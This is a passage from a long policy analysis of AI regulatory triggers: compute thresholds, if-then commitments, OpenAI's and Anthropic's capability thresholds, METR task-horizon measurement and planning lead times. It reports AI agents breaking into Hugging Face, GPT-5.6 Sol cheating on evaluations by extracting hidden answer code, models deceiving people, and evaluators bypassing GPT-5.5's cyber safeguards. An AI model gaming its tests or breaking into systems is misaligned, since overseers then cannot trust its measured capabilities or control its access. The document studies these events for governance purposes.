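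The EU's threshold has also been hard to change, even though Article 51 requires the Commission to revise it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission was about to brief member states on its plans to revise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that experts who had helped write the EU's code of practice for these models wanted a higher threshold too. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't committed itself by April 2026, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The official text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

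The delay has drawbacks, but frequent revision would too. A company may plan a training run a year ahead, and it can't prepare for duties that depend on a number the Commission might change in the meantime.

### How well compute measures risk

Better training methods steadily weaken a compute threshold. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability after t years is

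C(t) = C(0) / 3ᵗ

A capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start therefore takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. Over the three years from October 2023, the compute needed to match a model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴. On this assumption, a developer could now match the capability that the 2023 order was written to cover while staying below the EU's lower threshold.

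This might suggest lowering the line, but most of the people asking the Commission to revise it want it raised, because they are concerned about the growth of the largest training runs. If those runs grow fourfold a year, a model that led the field at 10²⁵ FLOP will be far behind two years later, when the leaders use 1.6 × 10²⁶. A regulator who wants to watch only the most advanced models therefore has to raise the line. But a higher line won't work for a regulator who worries about a fixed danger, such as a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon. That model takes less compute to train each year, so the line has to be lowered to keep covering it.

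The EU has mostly chosen a threshold that moves with the technology. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the targeted models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Mishcon de Reya reproduces a recital saying that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware do, and that benchmarks should supplement it.

Newer models don't always use more compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra training on difficult problems after its main training. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so this may have been a brief exception. Still, a regulatory threshold set between the two models' compute levels would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

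The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such cases were to be expected. Small models often outperform larger ones, better data can replace extra computation, and a trained model can improve if it has more time for each answer. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed threshold. If governments used compute at all, she wanted a threshold that moved with the distribution of recent models, together with other measures of risk.

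In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter, though they accept that it is an imperfect proxy. Developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it, and a compute threshold spares small firms that could never afford a run large enough to cross it. A capability test offers none of these advantages until somebody has built the model. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to decide which models regulators should look at, and evaluations to determine what precautions each one needs.

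They have the better argument as long as someone examines the models above the line and there is another way to catch a dangerous model below it. The EU has both in principle, since the Commission can designate models itself. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Hooker's criticism counts for more in California, where the law gives officials no equivalent power. A state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but a dangerous model could remain outside the law until legislators act on the advice.

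### Duties that rise with size or use

A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A developer that planned to train a model with 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP could cut the training compute by about 1 per cent and avoid the EU's presumption, with almost no loss in performance.

A duty that rose gradually would remove most of that incentive. Suppose a state charged AI companies for safety inspections. A flat fee of $5 million for every company with revenue above $500 million would give a company at $499 million a strong reason to delay a sale. If the fee were instead 1 per cent of revenue above $500 million, a company earning $501 million would pay $10,000, and one earning $1 billion would pay $5 million.

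Some duties, such as reporting an incident, can't be scaled this smoothly. But an auditor can spend more days at a larger company, or return more often. Some existing rules approximate a smooth increase with several steps. In Europe, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which brings documentation and copyright duties. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute set by the relevant threshold. The maximum EU fine also depends on size. It is €15 million for companies with turnover of up to €500 million, and rises in proportion to turnover above that.

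The FRONTIER Act would also vary its requirements by developer size. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but it predicts danger less well, since a start-up with little revenue could train a model that is good at attacking computer networks.

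A threshold based on use has the opposite weakness. The failed Utah bill would have required large developers to have child protection plans for chatbots with a million monthly users. This makes sense because each extra user is another person who might come to harm. But a model that a company uses only to automate its own research has no customers to count, so a legislator worried about an intelligence explosion would need a duty that applies inside the laboratory. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is working on one. Her revised version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

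### From July to December 2026

Soon after OpenAI traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models. These events fit Birkland's definition well because they were sudden, they suggested that worse could follow, and most officials learned of them when the public did.

The companies responded within weeks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that by 25 September, after another incident, OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models.

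On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the whole AI industry to slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Amodei wanted outside evaluators and permission for companies to coordinate on safety, but didn't mention that Europe had made much of this law a year earlier. In the United States, private plaintiffs have since sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to pace development, so agreeing to slow down carries a legal risk.

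Governments followed in late September. On the 25th the United States announced that it would set up a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days later President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee these measures. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating the leading AI companies.

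The accord has no compute threshold, revenue test or penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, and to aim for a first board review by the same date.

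The task force at that meeting was also new. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that it was created on 4 October under the Director of National Intelligence, and that its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Congress moved more slowly on safety. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't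 distinguish voters who feared rogue AI from those who feared higher electricity bills.

Congress seems to have responded faster to electricity costs. In September senators introduced a bill to speed up building permits and protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, and the president signed it on 3 December.

The FRONTIER Act hasn't passed, but the politics around it have changed. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess future incidents quickly and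 advise Congress on how to respond.

So far, events match about half of what Baumgartner and Jones would predict. Attention surged, people came to see AI differently, and the issue spread to the courts, the states and new parts of the federal government. The large change in federal safety law that sometimes follows hasn't happened. Their theory allows for either outcome, which makes it hard to refute.

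### Did the incidents cause the response?

Three of the supposed responses to the July break-ins don't fit the simple explanation that the break-ins forced governments to act, although the order of events supports it.

The EU gained its power to fine AI companies on 2 August, a date legislators had set in 2024. This was less than two weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry, which became public at the end of September, had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July incident. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had been working together on AI legislation for some time before they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after the first news of the attack. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their earlier draft, released on 4 June.

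Coincidences like these are likely in a busy year. If governments took notable steps on AI at random, once every three weeks on average, there would be a 49 per cent chance of at least one in the fortnight after any given incident. Anyone who counted every step that followed an incident as a response to it would find plenty of cases where incidents seem to have prompted governments to act.

A measure's content is better evidence of its cause than its date is. In the accord, the companies promised to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, which is what had gone wrong in July. The December deadlines suggest the same cause. An accord about AI in general might have concentrated on jobs, children or false information. The incidents therefore probably shaped what the companies promised, though by late September several executives had their own reasons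 for wanting an agreement.

Even when an incident does cause a law to pass, it may explain only the timing. If pressure for a law rises by one unit a month and legislators act when it reaches 12, an incident that adds five units in month seven will make them act at once. Without the incident, they would have acted five months later, although newspapers will credit it for the law. Three Mile Island may have played a similar role in the history of nuclear power.

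Institutions also acted on evidence of new capabilities, sometimes before anything had gone wrong. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release. Crowell & Moring say the order seems to be a reaction to the models' cyber risks. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the highest cyber level in OpenAI's own safety rules. The cause of this pause is clearer than the cause of any of the government's actions, because OpenAI had linked that level to precautions in advance.

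Governments have responded much less to OpenAI's suggestion in September that the AGI era had arrived. The nearest thing to an official response is the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning for now, and that the order places no duties on companies. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to consider. If Congress adopted a narrower or broader definition, laws that rely on the present one could cover different products.

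The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligent systems. Crowell & Moring report that its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running despite attempts to shut the system down. These abilities are observable, so the bill avoids some of the trouble with defining AGI. But existing systems have arguably shown the first two already, and a court would still have to decide how much a system must speed up research to meet the first criterion.

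Slow harms have no single event like the July break-ins to make them news. Employment among the youngest workers in exposed occupations, for example, has fallen further behind over several years. In July Senator Mark Warner proposed a fund to retrain workers, funded by revenue connected to data centres, but in November it was still only a proposal. A labour ministry that wants such a fund may have to wait until a large employer announces thousands of redundancies at once, and the announcement will help only if officials have a costed bill ready.

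## How can triggers be set on capabilities that keep growing?

A rule can tie precautions to what an AI model can do, so that nobody has to forecast when it will be able to do it. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains such rules. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model's release or development if the safeguards aren't ready.

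Karnofsky illustrated the idea with weapons of mass destruction:

| Part of the commitment | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can advise someone without expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon |
| Risk | Far more people could carry out such an attack |
| Safeguard | Determined users reliably fail to get this advice, and terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model |
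| Test | Experiments and sets of questions that show how close the model is to the capability |

He uses "a substantial chance" to mean something like more than 10 per cent, and he imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer that can't provide the safeguards should not release the model or even store it.

The test is the hardest part, because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon. They can give volunteers harmless tasks of similar difficulty, but such experiments are slow and expensive. More often, researchers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which are easier to answer than an attacker's requests for advice. A model that does badly on these is probably far from having the capability, but one that does well may still lack it. As models improve, developers therefore lose this evidence that the capability is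 far off. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests show that the capability is near.

People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects it next year will expect the safeguards to be needed soon, while someone who thinks it will never come will expect only the tests to be needed. But Karnofsky thought the approach suited harms that people can prevent in advance, and worked less well for harms that build up over many small incidents, as the loss of clerical jobs might.

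By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published commitments of this sort, and 16 companies had said they would have them by early 2025. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six capabilities that might warrant such commitments. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to follow once people had learned what worked.

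### OpenAI's cyber ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates how dangerous a model's abilities are in several areas, including cyberattack. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release. One rated "Critical", the top level, needs them during development as well.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first "High" model for cyber risk, a step that OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes as a precaution. The rating affected how OpenAI released the model, but did not prevent the release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that under this arrangement a later model, GPT-5.5, refused worrying cyber requests from ordinary users that spring but accepted them from people OpenAI had vetted.

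OpenAI's highest rating, "Critical", limited who could use GPT-6 Astra for hacking but did not prevent its release. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, it paused only internal work that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September Astra became the first OpenAI model rated "Critical" for cyber, and two days later the company began to release it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

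"Critical" had a stricter meaning two years earlier. Under the rules the Carnegie Endowment paper describes, OpenAI could not continue developing a model that still scored "critical" after safeguards.

The "High" and "Critical" ratings came about seven months apart. If a security agency needed a year to prepare for a "Critical" model and started when OpenAI announced its first "High" one, it would have been about five months late.

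A rule that applies when testers "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability also requires less proof than one that applies only when tests show that a model "has" it. If testers think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has the ability, the first rule applies and the second does not. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out such abilities completely, so the first rule, read literally, would eventually cover every strong model. A rule could avoid both extremes by stating a probability, such as 10 per cent, though testers would then have to defend their estimate.

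### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had suggested a similar "escape clause" in 2024 for a company whose rival had made no such commitments and was close to building a more capable model.

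Anthropic's exception could apply most of the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November essay that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of the essay.

The policy still contains thresholds, including one for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed this threshold.

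A threshold for AI research has caused more dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July, which has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects improvement in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the automation of research is plausibly the cause, rather than something like extra computing power.

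The policy requires a yes-or-no judgment about how much faster progress has become, which is a matter of degree. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, yet it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

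In November the answer varied from one document to the next:

- Early in the month, Anthropic's share prospectus said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line.
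- On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, argued that Anthropic had crossed it.
- On 9 November, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, an amended prospectus said that Anthropic had met it, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

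Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic's last two statements can both be true, since the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. The word "expect" in the policy allows for both, but it also makes the finding depend on how far ahead Anthropic looks. If progress is speeding up, a company that considers next year's models will find that it has reached the threshold sooner than one that considers only its current models.

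The answer also depends on how much of the acceleration has to come from AI. METR's central figures imply that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which would not meet a rule that required AI to double it alone. Anthropic's rule only requires AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it all together.

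According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to make its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened in its own AI development by the time it reached the threshold. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker says Anthropic has also put new frontier releases on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. These steps resemble the planned safeguards, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. But the policy didn't oblige Anthropic to stop, so the threshold may have affected only the timing.

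Anthropic has also adopted a rule that doesn't depend on any level of capability. Whenever it trains a model that advances the frontier, it keeps the model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every company. A company still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, but this is easier than deciding whether research has doubled in speed.

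### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

Both companies decide for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold. Outsiders can test a model and object, but they can't overrule the decision. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and released the model before the institute could properly check the final version. Transformer argues that no AI company should have the final say on whether a release is safe.

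METR depends on similar access. It evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block any conclusion based on non-public information. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

Companies have a reason to answer no, because a yes may delay a product, but they can also gain from a yes. A company selling shares may not mind investors hearing that its research has doubled in speed, and it may face lawsuits if its prospectus leaves out something important. A regulator would have neither incentive, though it might have less expertise. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, also objects that nobody has explained how to supervise officials who can halt AI development. He expects big companies with many lawyers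 to end up writing the rules.

One workable arrangement might be for an outside evaluator to estimate how far a capability has grown and publish the estimate's uncertainty, and for a named official to decide whether the estimate meets the rule. Under Anthropic's policy in August, the company did both, and until November the public saw only "not yet by a factor of 2".

### Working back from the level of concern

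A trigger set exactly at the dangerous level comes too late, since safeguards take time to build. The labour ministry had the same problem with its courses, which needed a year to set up. If a measure of capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in L months. For preparations that take L months to be ready when the measure reaches a level of concern D, work has to start at

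T = D × 2^(−L/d)

Here L has to cover all the time from when a capability exists to when the safeguards work, including the time to test the model, publish the result, decide and prepare.

Suppose a security agency is worried about AI that can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The agency needs 12 months to strengthen its computer networks and another two to measure and decide, so L is 14 months. If the task horizon doubles every seven months, it will double twice in that time, so the agency has to start when the horizon reaches 10 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double three and a half times, so the trigger should be about 3.5 hours.

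Both rates have some support. The seven-month doubling time is METR's original estimate, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, puts it at about three and a half months for recent models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months.

The table shows where the trigger for a 40-hour horizon belongs with different preparation times:

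| Total time needed | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 hours | 14 hours | 22 hours |
| 14 months | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 months | 21 minutes | 38 minutes | 3.7 hours |

With two years of preparation and the fastest growth, the agency would have to act when an AI could do 21-minute tasks. Few officials would rebuild a network in response to such a system, so slow projects probably have to start because of a forecast or for other reasons. The agency might do better to prepare faster. If the horizon doubles every four months, cutting four months from the preparation time doubles the trigger level, just as doubling the level of concern would.

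Different safeguards can have different triggers for the same danger. With a four-month doubling time, work that takes 14 months has to start at 3.5 hours, work that takes eight months at 10 hours, and work that takes four months at 20 hours. The agency can begin the long project while AI still seems harmless, and put off disruptive measures, such as disconnecting old systems, until the danger is closer.

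### The costs of early and late alarms

If the security agency assumes the wrong doubling time, it will be ready too late or too early. Suppose it sets the trigger at 10 hours and needs 14 months to prepare. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 40 hours after eight months, so the agency will be ready six months late, when AI can do 113-hour tasks. If the agency instead sets the trigger at 3.5 hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, it will be ready about ten and a half months early.

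The choice of trigger depends partly on how much harm a late trigger does compared with an early one. If each month the trigger fires late does ten times as much harm as each month it fires early, the lower trigger is better whenever the chance of the faster growth is above about 15 per cent. If a month late and a month early do equal harm, the lower trigger is better only if that chance is above about 64 per cent.

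Sarma and colleagues list the downsides of overdoing precautions against short timelines, including missed benefits from AI, burdens that large companies can bear more easily than start-ups, and research that nobody pursues. People tend to give these downsides too little weight because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. Sarma and colleagues add that planners can justify almost any spending on safety if they always compare these downsides with a possible catastrophe. They look for measures that stay useful whatever happens, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. An early alarm does little harm if it leads to measures like these.

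The more often officials check a noisy measure, the more false alarms they will get. If each monthly check has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly showing that a model has crossed the line, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 72 per cent. Waiting for two such results in a row reduces that to about 10 per cent, if the errors are independent. This is a reason for the labour ministry to require two quarters of high clerical unemployment before it releases money. But a second monthly check takes another month, in which a capability that doubles every four months grows by 19 per cent, so the trigger has to be lower to make up for the delay. Repeating a test also doesn't help if the test is flawed.

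### When METR's task horizon stops working

METR measures the task horizon with more than a hundred software tasks, and it has paid skilled people to complete most of them while being timed. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long AI agents spend on them, which is usually several times less than people do.

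The method needs some tasks that the agent can do and others that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit was. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The security agency's 10-hour trigger and 40-hour level of concern both lie inside that interval, so the agency couldn't tell from this result alone whether it should be starting its preparations or should already have finished them.

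Even a small correction can move a model back below a trigger. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, two minutes above the trigger of about 3.5 hours. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent models' values by as much as 20 per cent. In April, Lee gave GPT-5's horizon as 3 hours. An agency that had started work because of the January figure would have had to decide whether to stop. Agencies could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that a revision cancels an alarm only if it moves the measure well below the trigger.

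In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This is another reason to set triggers early. Triggers at 3.5 or 10 hours fall within the reliable range, but a rule that takes effect at 40 hours can't rely on these measurements. The 20-hour trigger for the four-month measures is also above the range, so the agency would need other evidence for it.

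A month later METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
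|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes at least four and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for judging whether a model can do honest work. A security agency might worry more about the cheating, since a model that can hack its own test may also be able to hack other systems.

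METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It didn't think that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR could still give a clear answer after its best-known measure had failed, but it had to rely on judgement.

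METR had published no newer horizons on its tracker by early September. The tracker didn't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and METR says it shouldn't be treated as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and publication can take much longer. Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Planners who rely on published horizons therefore need to add these delays to L.

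Even a good measurement leaves open which tasks matter. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and changing goals. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons on real research. He also finds that OpenAI's own horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. His objection is strong for the labour ministry, which is concerned with ordinary office work. It matters less to the security agency, because finding a flaw in a program is much more like METR's tasks.

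METR has also developed a measure that doesn't sort results into success and failure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that an "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget and the human above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. These figures are very uncertain and come from a single contest, but the measure may remain useful for longer because it doesn't rely on a fixed set of answers that models could exhaust.

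A rule should state in advance what happens if its measure fails. The agency might treat the trigger as met until someone produces a better measure, or give a named panel a month to decide from other evidence whether it has been met. Otherwise officials may keep waiting for a result that the measure can't provide.

### RAND's advice to planners

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts to build scenarios, and spend less effort arguing about the most likely year. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle. Since language models drafted most of the study under the researchers' direction, its advice is best judged on its reasoning.

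Sarma and colleagues also want explicit triggers for reassessment. For example, they say planners should revisit any scenario that assumes a long timeline if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second trigger needs a better definition before anyone can use it. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for research that Claude "led" in August may not measure substantial automation.

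Elsewhere in the study, however, they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. They think the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger commits officials only to reconsider their plan by a fixed date.

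The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite lesson from mostly the same history. It argues that anyone writing such a commitment in 2020 would have promised to pause if AI began to deceive people or pretend to share their goals. Models have since done this, or come close, so companies should pause now. Neither argument shows that binding triggers fail, because nobody had made binding promises about most of these milestones. But the post does show that a duty merely to reconsider is weak, because people get used to each new ability and may decide every time that it isn't so alarming.

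How firm a trigger should be probably depends on the kind of policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend different evidence for three areas:

| Area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Evidence of a dangerous capability, before release | The harm may come before widespread use |
| Research and innovation | No trigger, so support continues throughout | Training people and building computing facilities take years |
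| Work and training | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Governments can adjust their response as the effects appear |

They assume that disruption to work will take years, giving governments time to observe it and react. If AI automated many office jobs at once, retraining might not help, because there might be no comparable jobs to move to. Even in the slower case, they want governments to prepare in advance, including by setting up benefit systems and making room in the budget, because this takes years of legislation and administration. The labour ministry could therefore set up a retraining fund now and leave it empty until clerical unemployment reaches the agreed rate. This would reduce L from the time needed to pass a law to the time needed to make a payment.

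Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, many of these preparations will not be ready. They see this as a reason to start now on whatever officials can do quickly.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood planners have worked on a similar problem for much longer. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan assumed that the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, with a worst case of 2.7 metres. Building for the worst case might have wasted a great deal of money, but building only for the central forecast might have left London exposed. So the agency planned for the century with several alternative sequences of works such as raising walls, improving the Thames Barrier and, if necessary, building a new one.

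For each major step, the planners identified the water level at which the existing defences would no longer be good enough, and then worked back from it by the time needed to plan and build. Sea level rises by an amount each year, whereas the task horizon multiplies, so the calculation uses subtraction. If the level of concern is D, the sea rises by r a year and the work takes L years, the decision belongs at

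D − rL

Suppose a barrier can withstand 90 centimetres of sea-level rise and replacing it takes 30 years. The decision to replace it is due at 60 centimetres if the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, and at 45 centimetres if it rises by 1.5.

The plan also sets deadlines, which the agency revised in 2023 after a review. It brought the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050. The government is due to decide by 2040 how to protect the estuary at the end of the century, so that the new defences can be working by 2070. Councils and landowners can budget around these dates, and the agency can move them when its measurements change. It tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls and how often the Barrier closes, and reviews them every five years.

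The indicators need interpretation too. The Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in any earlier season, but 41 of those closures were to deal with heavy river flow after exceptional rain. The total was therefore a misleading measure of the rising sea. The agency could tell the causes apart because it recorded the reason for each closure. METR had to separate causes in a similar way when it tried to work out how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI.

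AI capabilities are harder to monitor than the Thames. Anyone can put a gauge in the river, but only AI companies can measure their unreleased models, and models can cheat on tests. The Environment Agency's five-year reviews are frequent enough because the sea rises only a few centimetres between them. If the task horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold even between yearly reviews, so Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time.
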